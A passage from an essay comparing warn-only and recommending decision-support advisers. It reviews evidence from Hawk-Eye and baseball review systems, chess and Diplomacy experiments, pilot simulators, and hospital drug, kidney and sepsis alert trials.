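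An AI adviser that only gives warnings would have the same weakness as Hawk-Eye, which the club says is not AI. If the adviser crashed or lost access to the latest case counts, the minister would hear nothing, just as she would if it had checked her order and found nothing wrong. The people on Centre Court could see where the ball landed, but her staff might sign off orders for weeks before a bad outcome made them suspicious. When a system must give a recommendation for every decision, users notice if one is missing. A warn-only adviser needs a separate signal to show that it is running.

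Even when an adviser is running, it may not be checking for the relevant flaw. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) reports that models given a narrow task leave out hazards they would otherwise mention, and argues that people who trust a model would find it hard to notice the omission. An adviser told to check orders for legal errors might therefore not warn about an order based on old case counts, while the minister assumes it has checked everything.

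### How vetoes change proposals

Before 2025, players at Wimbledon used Hawk-Eye to appeal against calls by human line judges. The men's professional tour had introduced these appeals in March 2006. Officials called each ball without seeing Hawk-Eye's reading, and a player who disagreed could challenge the call. A screen then showed the crowd where the ball had landed, and if the officials were wrong, Hawk-Eye's reading replaced their call. This resembled a hard stop more than a warning, because the officials could not override it. Unlike a warn-only adviser, Hawk-Eye also supplied the right answer, since a ball can only be in or out.

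Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2026), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, studied how the officials' own calls changed once players could challenge them. They reconstructed these calls for 698 men's matches, 109 of them from before challenges were allowed. Hawk-Eye's cameras were already recording at some tournaments then, so the researchers could measure mistakes in both periods against the same standard.

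Officials became more reluctant to call close balls out when their calls were subject to review. When a ball landed out by less than 20 mm, they wrongly called it in 8.6 percentage points more often, up from about 25%. When a ball landed in by less than 20 mm, they wrongly called it out 4.1 points less often.

This is probably because some corrections are more awkward than others. When Hawk-Eye shows that a ball called in was out, the challenger ordinarily wins the point. But a wrong "out" call stops the rally, so the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may dispute that decision too. After Hawk-Eye reversed one of their calls during a match, officials also became less likely to make the same kind of mistake on close balls, and this change was larger after wrong "out" calls.

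The tournaments did not adopt review at random, so something else may have changed at the same time. When Almog and colleagues compared only tournaments observed both with and without review, the shift was about 30% smaller and no longer statistically significant. The adjustment after reversals supports their explanation but is also inconclusive, because players choose which calls to challenge.

Officials showed no sign of taking less care because Hawk-Eye could correct them. Their error rate on all balls within 100 mm of the line fell by 1.1 percentage points, which is not statistically significant. On serves within 20 mm of the line, the error rate rose by 7.3 points, while on other shots within 100 mm it fell by 2.3 points, a result of borderline significance. These officials had to make each call before they could learn whether it was right, and a mistake embarrassed them in front of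 a stadium. A minister who gets private warnings before she signs anything has less reason to be careful.

The shift makes the value of a veto harder to estimate. Applying Hawk-Eye's correction rates to the officials' old calls gives a predicted reduction of 3.7 mistakes per 100 close calls. The actual reduction, given the calls officials made under review, was 4.9 per 100. If all mistakes are equally bad and corrections have no downside, review was therefore about 32% more valuable than predicted. But if a wrong "in" call does more than about four times as much harm as a wrong "out" call, review was less valuable than predicted.

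A ministry that tested a hard stop on last year's orders would run into the same problem, because officials would write different orders once the stop was in place. Suppose a blocked shipment causes a public row, but few people mind when the adviser blocks a proposal to wait. Officials would then propose waiting more often, even when they should ship the drug. This could slow the ministry down even if the adviser judged every order correctly.

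People may also learn from an adviser's objections, as clinicians in primary care did when they learned to avoid red alerts. A large recent test comes from baseball, where in 2026 the US major leagues began to let players challenge an umpire's ball and strike calls by appealing to an automated system. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) analysed 8,447 challenges and found that the system overturned 53.6% of the challenged calls. Umpires' calls moved closer to the automated strike zone than earlier trends would predict, although the league also changed the official definition of the zone that year.

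After the system overturned a call, umpires adjusted their next decisions near the same edge of the strike zone, but the adjustment did not consistently last into the next game. Umpires received this feedback only when a player challenged a call. Players left many wrong calls unchallenged, so an umpire could not safely treat the lack of a challenge as evidence that a call was right.

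## Experiments comparing warnings with recommendations

Skitka's and Lyell's experiments differed in both the task and the form of advice, so comparing them can't show whether the form of advice matters. Testing that requires keeping the task the same and changing what the adviser may say. Several teams have done this, but most did not test warnings against a proposed action.

### Best moves and critical moments in chess

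Chess suits such a comparison because a computer can reliably tell good moves from bad ones. Poulidis, Ge, Bastani and colleagues report a chess experiment with about 300 players from 55 countries in a 2025 working paper, *Action vs. attention signals for human-AI collaboration*. They also describe it for general readers in INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* The players ranged from amateurs to professionals, and 36 held master titles. In some games, an AI tool showed players the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it told them only that the moment was critical, and in the rest they had no help.

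At the critical moments, players did best when they saw the suggested move, though the flag alone also helped. On the moves that followed, players who had received only a flag played better, while those who had been shown a move made more mistakes and took longer to decide. The researchers call this decline the "uncharted waters" effect. One participant admitted getting lazy and trusting the suggested moves "without calculating".

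Players did better with either flags or recommended moves than with no help. Flags gave experts over 70% of the benefit of being shown the move, and gave weaker players a smaller share. A ban on recommendations would therefore have deprived experts of up to 30% of the benefit, and weaker players of more. Supporters of a warn-only rule can reply that skilled people get most of the value of advice from learning where to look.

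However, these flags came before the player had proposed a move. A warn-only chess adviser would wait until the player had picked a move, then warn them if it was a mistake. Unlike a flag, this warning rules out a move, so the immediate gain might be larger. The benefit for later moves might be smaller, because the flags made players slow down before choosing, whereas a player with a warn-only adviser could choose quickly and see whether it objects.

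People may also think differently about a plan once they have formed it. Irandoust cites research in which people readily accepted information that supported their beliefs but analysed threatening information closely and sometimes refuted it. A player might therefore think harder about a warning than about a flag, but spend some of that effort defending the move.

### Advice that people can follow up

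One possible reason players do worse after seeing the best move is that they stop calculating and lose track of the game, as Poulidis and colleagues argue. Another is that the move leads to positions only a much stronger player can handle. If that is the main problem, designers could solve it by improving the recommendations instead of banning them.

*Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) tested recommendations tailored to the individual chess player. The researchers trained a model on 256 million positions from online games to predict how a player with a given rating would move and how the game would end. Their assistant recommends the move with the best expected result for that player. Suppose one move would give a perfect player a 90% chance of winning but a club player only 50%, while another would give them 80% and 65%.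 A chess engine recommends the first move to everyone, but this assistant would recommend the second to the club player.

To decide when to step in, the assistant calculates

Δ = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where s is the position and a is a possible move. Q(s, a) is the player's expected result after making that move and then playing as usual, and V(s) is the expected result if the player chooses this move unaided as well. The assistant intervenes when the best available move has a large Δ.

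In simulations, these interventions usually did better than the best moves from Stockfish, a leading chess engine. In a trial with 20 people and 600 games, they significantly improved the results of players with low or medium skill and did as well as Stockfish's moves for strong players. The objectively best action is therefore not always the best one to recommend, even when the person follows the advice. A health minister might likewise do better with a simple plan that her ministry can carry out than with an ideal one that goes wrong partway through.

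A warn-only adviser could also use Δ to decide when to object, but the formula would overstate the benefit because it assumes that the player then makes the best available move, which the adviser is not allowed to reveal.

### Criticism in the blood bank

The experiment closest to the warn-only idea involved laboratory staff who identify antibodies in patients' blood. Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology*, which reports work from the 1990s that the journal put online much later. Each of 32 certified technologists used a computer in one of two roles. In one, it completed parts of the analysis whenever they asked. In the other, it monitored their analysis and criticised it as they worked. Technologists made 29% more errors when the computer did parts of the analysis than when it criticised theirs.

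Irandoust describes related findings by the same team on cases that the computer's knowledge did not fit. People with the partly automated system made more errors on these cases at every level of competence, but probably for different reasons. Some did not know enough to see that the computer's method was inappropriate. Others knew a similar method but may have misjudged what the computer was doing because, unlike the critic, it did not give them regular feedback. Those whose knowledge matched the computer's may have relied on it too heavily. When the computer acted as a critic, gaps in its knowledge did not make results worse.

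This is probably because the technologists had already done their own analysis when the critic objected, and could fall back on it if the objection was wrong. Supporters of a warn-only rule expect that a minister's staff would also have their own analysis to fall back on. But the study was a small pilot, and it compared criticism with a computer that did part of the job, which is more than recommending an answer. Objections also reveal more in a blood bank than they would in a ministry, because technologists identify antibodies largely by ruling out candidates. An objection to ruling one out is in effect an instruction to keep it.

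The critic may have helped because of its timing. An adviser that makes recommendations could also wait for a proposal and stay silent most of the time. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) tested an algorithm that gives advice only when it is likely to help the user. In a large experiment, people made significantly better decisions with this advice than with fixed advice. They also responded to it more positively, and it helped them learn. Some of the benefits that supporters expect from a warn-only rule may therefore come from advising less often.

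The chess experiment better separates the effect of the advice's timing from that of its content, because players received flags and best moves at the same kind of moment. Players given only a flag did worse at that point than those shown the best move, but did better afterwards.

### Routes around a storm

*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) reports an experiment in which 30 airline pilots each used one of three versions of a planning program to deal with bad weather on four simulated flights. Ten pilots had to draw new routes on a map themselves, and the program worked out the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes. Another ten could also ask the program for the shortest route that kept within limits they set on turbulence and rain. For the remaining ten, the program proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem,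 though they could also use the other tools.

Pilots who drew their own routes got figures about them but had to judge for themselves whether the routes were good. No version included criticism of a pilot's route, so the experiment shows how recommendations change planning but not how warnings would.

| Number of pilots out of ten who chose this route | Drew routes themselves | Could request a route | Automatically received a route |
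|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 1: the computer's route, which was reasonable | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Flight 2: a southern route, which was less efficient | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Flight 3: the computer's eastern route, which was poor | 1 | 3 | 4 |

On the first flight, most pilots who drew their own route kept farther from the storm. They had to zoom in on the map to choose the next leg, and there they could see how close one option came to the forecast storm. Most of the others looked at the computer's finished route on a national map and thought it was fine. Layton and colleagues consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation, because the tools affected what pilots looked at and therefore what they thought about. The researchers had not predicted the difference, and they write that they had failed to consider how the uncertain weather would affect these pilots.

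On the second flight, recommendations clearly helped. The wind made it better to pass north of the storm, but four of the pilots who drew their own routes went south, and three pilots in that group never looked at the winds. The southern routes took about eight minutes longer and used 3% more fuel. A warning about the headwinds might have helped just as much.

On the third flight, the computer treated the weather forecast as certain and proposed a route between two severe thunderstorms. Four of the ten pilots who automatically received this route accepted it, while one pilot came up with it unaided. With such small groups, a gap at least this large would arise about 30% of the time if the versions made no difference.

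Nine of the ten pilots who received the poor route considered alternatives, working out routes on more than one side of the storms. Several looked at a better route to the west but rejected it because the forecast showed moderate turbulence towards the end. They then went back to the computer's route, which they examined less strictly. Pilots could also make serious mistakes on their own. One who drew his own route flew all the way around the storm to the east, using 24% more fuel than he would have on the western route.

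A warn-only version of this program could have made matters worse. The automatic suggestion had to avoid all turbulence and rain. A warning system using that standard would have warned against the western route but not the eastern one, and a pilot who had found the western route himself might then have dropped it, even though it was better. Layton and colleagues suggest that the computer could instead show the best route on each side of a storm, or warn pilots when a route might come too close to a developing problem. Such a warning would work only if the computer allowed for errors in the forecast.

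The fourth flight had no single right route. Passing south of an isolated storm took three minutes longer and used about 2% more fuel than passing north, but a third of the pilots went south to be safer. Seven of the ten pilots who automatically received a recommendation to go north did so, compared with five in each of the other groups. This difference was not statistically significant, but it illustrates how a recommendation could settle a question of values on which experienced people disagree.

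### When the adviser is wrong

*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) reports another simulator experiment, in which pilots had to cope with ice on their aircraft. The 27 pilots flew 20 approaches each. Nine had a status display with information about the icing, nine had a command display with instructions for responding to it, and nine had neither.

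Accurate information from either a status display or a command display helped pilots handle icing. When the information was wrong, they did worse than pilots without a display, especially if they had a command display or the type of icing was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder conclude that status displays may be preferable in dangerous settings unless designers can assume the system is perfectly reliable.

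A status display provides situation alerts, so this result supports withholding recommendations but does not show that warnings are safer. False warnings also misled most of Lyell's students. The result for unfamiliar icing is worrying for governments, because ministers are most likely to want advice in a crisis unlike any they have seen, when they would be least able to recognise bad advice and the adviser may be more likely to give it.

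Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, compared wrong advice with missing advice. Participants used an aid that worked correctly repeatedly before failing for the first time. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy far more than missing advice did. This suggests that an adviser should hold back when it is unsure. But users of a warn-only adviser expect silence, so they may not notice when a warning is missing.

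In the NASA talk *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) compared automation to a tree, which falls harder the taller it is. Automation that does more for people helps them more when it is right and hurts them more when it fails. Whether a recommendation is better than a warning therefore depends on how often the adviser is right.

Let r be the probability that the adviser is right. A recommendation gains G₁ when it is right and loses L₁ when it is wrong, while a flag gains G₂ and loses L₂. The recommendation is better on average when

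r × (G₁ − G₂) > (1 − r) × (L₁ − L₂)

Suppose a correct recommendation gains 10 points and a correct flag gains 7, roughly the ratio for chess experts. If a wrong recommendation loses 20 points and a wrong flag loses 5, both invented values, the recommendation is better when the adviser is right more than 83% of the time. For a novice who gains only 3 points from a correct flag, the threshold is 68%.

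A chess engine easily passes both thresholds. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings writes that automated support is effective when a correct and comprehensive algorithm can reach accurate decisions quickly. She adds that no algorithm can always respond correctly, because future situations and people's reactions are unpredictable. An AI adviser to a health ministry could be right 95% of the time on routine orders and much less often in a new epidemic. Its overall record would be a poor guide to whether it should make recommendations in an emergency.

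### Where recommendations work better

Aircraft collision avoidance is a strong case for recommendations because the problem is narrow and pilots have very little time. The simpler system, TCAS I, gives only traffic advisories, which warn of nearby aircraft, so pilots must decide whether to climb or descend. The other crew may be making the same decision, and both could choose to descend. TCAS II adds resolution advisories, which recommend a manoeuvre. If both aircraft carry TCAS II, the two systems coordinate their advice so that one crew climbs while the other descends.

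A warn-only version would be worse than either, because two crews flying straight towards each other would get no message until one of them proposed a manoeuvre. INSEAD Knowledge also uses collision avoidance as an example of a decision where the AI should recommend an action. It adds that recommendations may suit people too exhausted to think a problem through, if the system is reliable.

Novices may have enough time but be unable to find a better plan. Suppose an adviser catches every flawed proposal, and each proposal from a novice team has an 80% chance of being flawed. The team will need five attempts on average to find a sound one. An expert team whose proposals have a 20% chance of being flawed will need 1.25. If each proposal takes a day to prepare, the novices lose four days on average to flawed proposals, while the experts lose a quarter of a day. This calculation assumes that people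 do not learn from the objections, so it probably exaggerates the delay for novices who are given good reasons.

Advice from a strong AI can largely make up for inexperience. In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) adapted CICERO, an AI agent with superhuman skill at *Diplomacy*, to suggest moves and messages that fit a player's intentions. Players in this board game negotiate alliances and try to conquer Europe. In a dozen games, the advice helped novices compete with experienced players and sometimes do better.

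In the *Diplomacy* experiment, players could benefit from reading the advice even when they did not follow it. This is evidence against the view that recommendations simply replace people's own thinking, since a player can also use a recommendation as a second opinion to test a plan. The experiment varied which suggestions players received but did not compare suggestions with criticism, so it cannot show whether objections to players' own moves would have helped them as much.

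The more an adviser's ability exceeds the user's, the more useful help a warn-only rule withholds, but the harder it is for the user to notice when the adviser is wrong. Irandoust cites the argument that recommendation systems put people in a paradoxical position, because people must overrule, when necessary, a machine that is supposed to be more competent than they are. Warnings create the same difficulty, though a specific objection is easier to check than a complete plan.

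## Overrides, hard stops and patient outcomes in hospital alert systems

Hospital software flags proposed actions on a far larger scale than any laboratory experiment could. When a doctor enters a prescription, the software checks it against rules about allergies, doses, kidney function and the patient's other drugs. If the prescription breaks a rule, a message appears, but the doctor can usually go ahead anyway. Most of these messages are warnings in the sense used here, and hospitals record how doctors respond to them. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports 4.4 million alerts for 5.1 million prescribed medicines at two Saudi hospitals, where staff overrode 95% of the alerts.

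### How often doctors override drug warnings

Doctors override most warnings in many hospitals. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. A high rate could mean that doctors ignore good advice or that the advice is poor. In many of the studies, pharmacists or physicians therefore judged whether the overrides were appropriate, and the share they approved ranged from 29.4% to 100% across studies.

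| What the warning was about | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |
| Risks for older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |

Each research team used its own criteria, which may partly explain the very wide range for drug interactions. At least some of the overridden warnings mattered, since five of the studies looked at harm to patients and linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug events.

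Many other warnings were not clinically relevant. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, cites an analysis in which the share of clinically relevant alerts ranged from 8% to 83%, with most results between 20% and 40%. The systems caught between 38% and 91% of the problems they should have caught. The minister's adviser would be fairly typical of these systems, since 25% of its warnings are right and it catches 80% of the problems it should.

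A warning can be correct in general and still be useless for a particular patient. For example, candesartan and spironolactone can together raise potassium to dangerous levels, but a doctor need not change the prescription if the patient's potassium is normal. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (Bauer, Busse and colleagues, 2025) examined this problem at Erlangen University Hospital in Germany, where the software produced 1,799 alerts for 160 patients. Pharmacists checked 647 of these, including every alert the software rated as severe. They judged 83% of the checked alerts correct, but only 16% both correct and relevant to the patient.

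The Erlangen pharmacists also reviewed the patients' medication themselves. They raised 244 points with doctors, 158 of which did not come from the software, and doctors accepted 92% of all their suggestions. Doctors who often override software alerts may therefore still welcome objections from a person who has filtered out the irrelevant ones. But the pharmacists could also propose a remedy and discuss it on the ward round, so filtering may not be the only reason doctors accepted their suggestions.

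*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) reports that doctors and other prescribers at a hospital in Alabama overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy warnings in one year. Fewer than 10% of the warnings were for the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest were for related drugs. In 70% of cases, the patient had already received the drug that set off the warning. In 52%, they had received it after staff recorded the allergy, so many of the overrides were probably sensible.

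However, prescribers at this hospital also overrode 98.5% of the warnings about potentially life-threatening reactions. They may have had good reasons in each case, but Masud and colleagues also consider it possible that overriding had become automatic. Physicians told the researchers that they often expect a false alarm and select a meaningless reason for the override, such as the default option. Ignoring warnings can be rational when few are correct, but doctors who no longer read them cannot identify the correct ones.

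Doctors are more likely to follow warnings that are more specific. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examines 2,361 warnings about anti-inflammatory painkillers that the patient's genes made riskier. Doctors overrode only 37% of them. They overrode 60% when the patient had taken such a drug before and about 4% otherwise, which suggests that they took the patient's history into account.

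Using more information from patients' records can also reduce false alarms without increasing misses. AHRQ describes a comparison of two commercial systems on the same patients. The one that used more of this information gave 93% fewer alerts and caught more of the real problems.

*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025), a review of 69 studies, includes a randomised trial that tested whether more selective warnings made prescribing safer in nine Dutch intensive care units. The units began to show warnings only for drug combinations that pose a high risk in intensive care, and patients received 12% fewer of these combinations. Four of the units had not used warnings about drug combinations before, so the result combines the effect of removing irrelevant warnings with that of introducing relevant ones.

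### Reminders, warnings and mandatory changes

Hospitals can also increase compliance by making warnings harder to override. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines a system with three levels of objection at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. In 2024 the system flagged 123,914 prescriptions, about 5% of the total.

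| Level | What the doctor had to do | Prescriptions flagged | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 1% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 68,341 | 54% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 97% |

At the warning level, a pharmacist who was online could review the doctor's reason. If the pharmacist approved or did not respond within 30 seconds, the prescription went through. If the pharmacist disapproved, the doctor could revise the prescription or insist on it by giving a further reason.

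The difference between 1% and 54% suggests that even a small demand on the doctor can have a large effect. However, the hospital did not assign the levels at random, so the objections at each level probably differed in other ways too. The system stopped 68% of the prescriptions it flagged for dose or frequency, but under 2% of those it flagged because the drug did not suit the diagnosis. A doctor can fix a dose by changing a number, but an objection to the drug itself means reconsidering the whole treatment. If most objections to the drug were reminders, the level alone does not explain why doctors ignored them.

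One nasal spray accounted for 37% of all the prescriptions the system stopped. In April 2024, pharmacists revised the dosage rules for children aged 3 to 11, and the number of flagged prescriptions for the spray rose from between two and four a month to 3,022 in May. The rise came from the new rules, since doctors are unlikely to have changed their prescribing that much in a few weeks. The measured base rate of flawed actions therefore depends on the standard the adviser applies. From June to December, doctors still entered flagged doses of the spray about 1,800 times a month, so the system seems to have done more to correct individual prescriptions than to change how doctors prescribe.

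The study counts how many prescriptions the system stopped, but not how many it should have stopped. Pharmacists reviewed the doctor's reasons in only about 1% of cases. When they gave a decision, they sided with the doctor 80% of the time, though the 30-second limit gave them little time to find fault. If their judgement was sound, a stricter system would have blocked many acceptable prescriptions.

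### The warfarin trial

A randomised trial in Philadelphia, published by Brian Strom and his colleagues in 2010, showed that a strong alert can delay treatment patients need. The researchers wanted to stop doctors from prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to have bleeding complications. According to Penn Medicine, Strom called this "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter", and thought doctors were ignoring ordinary alerts because there were so many.

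The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two medical centres to either a "nearly hard stop" or the usual system, in which a pharmacist intervened. The nearly hard stop blocked the order unless the clinician certified through a deliberately inconvenient process that the patient needed both drugs. It was slightly weaker than a hard stop as defined here, because clinicians could release the order themselves.

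Between August 2006 and February 2007, these clinicians set off 342 alerts. The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the nearly-hard-stop group and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the other group.

But four patients in the nearly-hard-stop group waited too long for a drug they needed, two for warfarin and two for the antibiotic. None of them came to harm, but the university's review board ended the trial early. The board had initially refused to approve the trial because it thought the new system would so obviously work that leaving some patients with the usual one would be unethical.

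The main measure could not reveal this problem, because giving up on an urgently needed drug also counted as a desired response. Some patients need both drugs, and about 300 a year receive them together at the two Penn hospitals, in some cases because they have HIV. Bell and colleagues describe the delays in warfarin treatment as "inadvertent warfarin discontinuation". An alert against a combination leaves the doctor to work out which drug to drop, and some patients seem to have lost the one they should have kept.

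Clinicians gave the desired response to 111 of the 194 alerts. At the usual group's rate, they would have done so for about 26. The nearly hard stop therefore changed about 85 more orders and delayed treatment for four patients, or one delay for every 21 extra changes. Whether this was worthwhile also depends on how many bleeds it prevented. If one in 50 patients on both drugs had a serious bleed (an invented figure), 85 changes would prevent about two. The four delays might then be acceptable if delays usually do no harm, but not if some of them cause fatal clots.

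An ordinary warning might have avoided the delays but might also have had little effect. In another randomised trial cited by AHRQ, warnings that doctors could easily override did not significantly reduce prescriptions of drugs that are unsafe with warfarin. After their own trial, the Philadelphia hospitals continued to have a pharmacist call the doctor. A call takes staff time, but the pharmacist can find out whether the patient needs both drugs.

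### Three trials of kidney alerts

Most research on alerts measures what doctors prescribe, not what happens to their patients. Bell and colleagues reviewed 69 studies and found that alerts improved prescribing in 58 of them. Only 11 of the studies looked at patient outcomes, and 7 of those found a benefit. Improved prescribing was also more common in the less rigorous studies, occurring in 50 of the 56 without randomisation compared with 8 of the 13 randomised trials.

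F. Perry Wilson's group at Yale University ran three large randomised trials on acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that affects about 15% of hospital patients. It often causes no symptoms, and doctors record fewer than half of all cases. The main outcome in each trial was whether patients got worse, needed dialysis or died within 14 days.

Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, tested a situation alert that told clinicians little more than the diagnosis. It appeared when they opened the patient's record and linked to a standard set of tests. Of 6,030 patients at six hospitals, 21.3% of those with the alert had a bad outcome, compared with 20.9% of those without it. False alarms cannot explain the lack of benefit, because all but 11 patients had a kidney injury.

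At the two non-teaching hospitals, which had 765 of the patients, 15.6% of patients with the alert died within 14 days, compared with 8.6% of those without it. The risk of death was therefore 82% higher with the alert, or 58% higher after adjusting for differences between the patients. At the four teaching hospitals, slightly fewer patients died with the alert, but the difference was not statistically significant. Wilson and colleagues had planned to compare hospitals, but thought of grouping them by teaching status only after seeing the results. They think the finding is unlikely to be due to chance, but call it "hypothesis generating".

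The researchers could not find out how the alert might have harmed patients. Clinicians who saw it ordered intravenous fluids for slightly more patients (38.4%, up from 34.8%), but neither the extra fluids nor the number of other alerts explained the deaths. The alert may have distracted staff from more important care, or made doctors feel they had to act even when treatment was unnecessary, perhaps because they feared lawsuits. A warning against a treatment would not create the same pressure to act, though it could still distract people. The hospitals had waived patients' consent because they thought an alert could do little harm.

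The next trial, *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023), tested an alert that encouraged doctors to stop specific drugs: anti-inflammatory painkillers, certain blood-pressure drugs and proton pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid. All 5,060 patients were taking at least one of these. Of the three interventions, this was the closest to a warning because it advised against a treatment. However, the doctor had already started the treatment, and the alert recommended a specific action, stopping the drug.

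Doctors stopped at least one of the drugs within 24 hours for 61.1% of patients with the alert and 55.9% of those without it. Bad outcomes were slightly less common with the alert (23.1% compared with 25.3%), but the difference was not statistically significant. Among patients on proton pump inhibitors, the difference was larger and statistically significant (27% compared with 31%).

Even if the overall difference was real, it probably did not come mainly from stopping the drugs. The alert led doctors to stop a drug for about 5 more patients in every 100, and there were about 2 fewer bad outcomes per 100 patients. To explain that difference, stopping a drug would have had to prevent a bad outcome in roughly 40% of these extra patients, but only about 25% of patients without the alert had a bad outcome. For patients on proton pump inhibitors, the researchers estimated that stopping those drugs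 explained only about 11% of the benefit. The rest may be due to chance or to other changes in care.

The last trial replaced automatic advice with individual recommendations from experts. In Aklilu, Menez and colleagues' *Early, Individualized Recommendations for Hospitalized Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, a physician and a pharmacist recommended tests, fluids and drugs within an hour of each diagnosis. They wrote recommendations for all 4,003 patients, but the computer sent them to doctors for only half of the patients, chosen at random. The researchers could therefore see how often doctors took the recommended steps without receiving the advice.

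Within 24 hours, doctors carried out 33.8% of the recommendations they received and 24.3% of those they never saw. Since the experts made between three and four recommendations per patient, this amounts to about one extra action for every three patients. Bad outcomes were no less common when doctors received the recommendations (19.8%, compared with 18.4% when they didn't).

| What clinicians received | Patients enrolled | Change in care | Bad outcomes with and without it |
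|---|---|---|---|
| The diagnosis | 2018–2019 | Fluids ordered for 38.4% instead of 34.8% | 21.3% and 20.9% |
| Names of drugs to stop | 2020–2021 | Drug stopped for 61.1% instead of 55.9% | 23.1% and 25.3% |
| Recommendations from experts | 2021–2024 | 33.8% carried out instead of 24.3% | 19.8% and 18.4% |

The trials in the table tested three forms of advice, but they differed in too many other ways for a fair comparison. The second included only patients on certain drugs and took place during the covid pandemic, when hospital patients were sicker. The third added a second hospital system. A direct comparison would assign similar patients at the same hospitals to the different forms of advice.

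### Wilson's four reasons why alerts fail

Wilson sums up these disappointments in what he calls the "Grand Unified Theory of Electronic Alerts". According to a summary of his talk, Rethinking Clinical Trials' *A Trial of a “Kidney Action Team” for Hospitalized Patients* (2025), an alert cannot work under any of these conditions:

- The doctor already knows about the problem.
- The doctor does not care about it.
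- The doctor has no specific action to take in response.
- The action does not improve the outcome.

The trials offer possible examples. Without an alert, doctors stopped anti-inflammatory painkillers for 79% of patients, probably because most already knew the risk, and the alert raised this only to 82%. The diagnosis-only alert did not propose a treatment. The alert about specific drugs led doctors to stop blood-pressure drugs more often (71%, up from 62%), but these patients did no better, perhaps because stopping the drugs both helps and harms the kidneys.

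These conditions also explain why an alert's average benefit can be small even when it sometimes helps a great deal. Suppose that 40% of doctors do not know about a problem, half of those act when they see the alert, and acting prevents a bad outcome for 5% of patients. The alert then prevents a bad outcome for

0.4 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.01

or 1% of patients. The diagnosis-only trial was large enough to reliably detect a fall from 24.5% to 19.6%, but could easily have missed a benefit of 1%. Its results are compatible with anything from a 7% reduction in the risk of a bad outcome to a 13% increase.

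*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients, including Wilson's first two trials in the table, which makes smaller effects easier to detect. Alerts had no clear effect on deaths (relative risk 0.96, 95% confidence interval 0.89 to 1.03). Kidney injuries were 9% less likely to get worse with alerts, and 15% less likely in studies where the alert came with recommendations or a standard package of care. However, the studies that added recommendations were not a random selection, and Chen and colleagues consider the evidence on worsening injuries premature.

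Patients whose doctors received alerts were also 16% more likely to have dialysis. The alerts could have led to unnecessary dialysis, or helped doctors recognise sooner which patients needed it. Chen and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as very low.

### Why sepsis alerts may work better

Results are more encouraging for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (Kim, Ko and colleagues, 2024) combined 22 studies with 19,580 patients. Patients in hospitals with alert systems had a 19% lower risk of death and received antibiotics and fluids sooner. The risk of death was 22% lower with electronic alerts. It was 14% lower with other methods, such as announcements to staff, but that difference was not statistically significant.

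Wilson's conditions suggest why sepsis alerts might work better than kidney alerts. Staff in a crowded emergency department can easily overlook sepsis, and delay is dangerous. Once they recognise it, they have a standard list of steps to follow, including giving antibiotics and fluids. Experienced staff therefore know how to respond to an alert that contains only the diagnosis.

The evidence on sepsis is weaker than it appears from these numbers, because only one of the 22 studies, with 598 patients, was a randomised trial. Hospitals often introduce alerts along with training and other improvements, so a comparison over time may not separate the effect of the alerts from the effects of the other changes. The same problem affects research on kidney alerts. Wilson's group cites a study of 64,512 patients in which the death rate fell from 10.2% to 9.4% after a hospital system introduced kidney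 alerts, but the group's own randomised trials found no such benefit.

*Digital innovation in healthcare* uses records of 718,000 patients in England's National Health Service to try to separate the effect of sepsis screening from existing trends. The odds of death were 5% to 12% lower after hospital groups introduced screening, without adjusting for earlier trends. When the researchers adjusted for them, the reduction was statistically significant in two of the three groups that had introduced screening.

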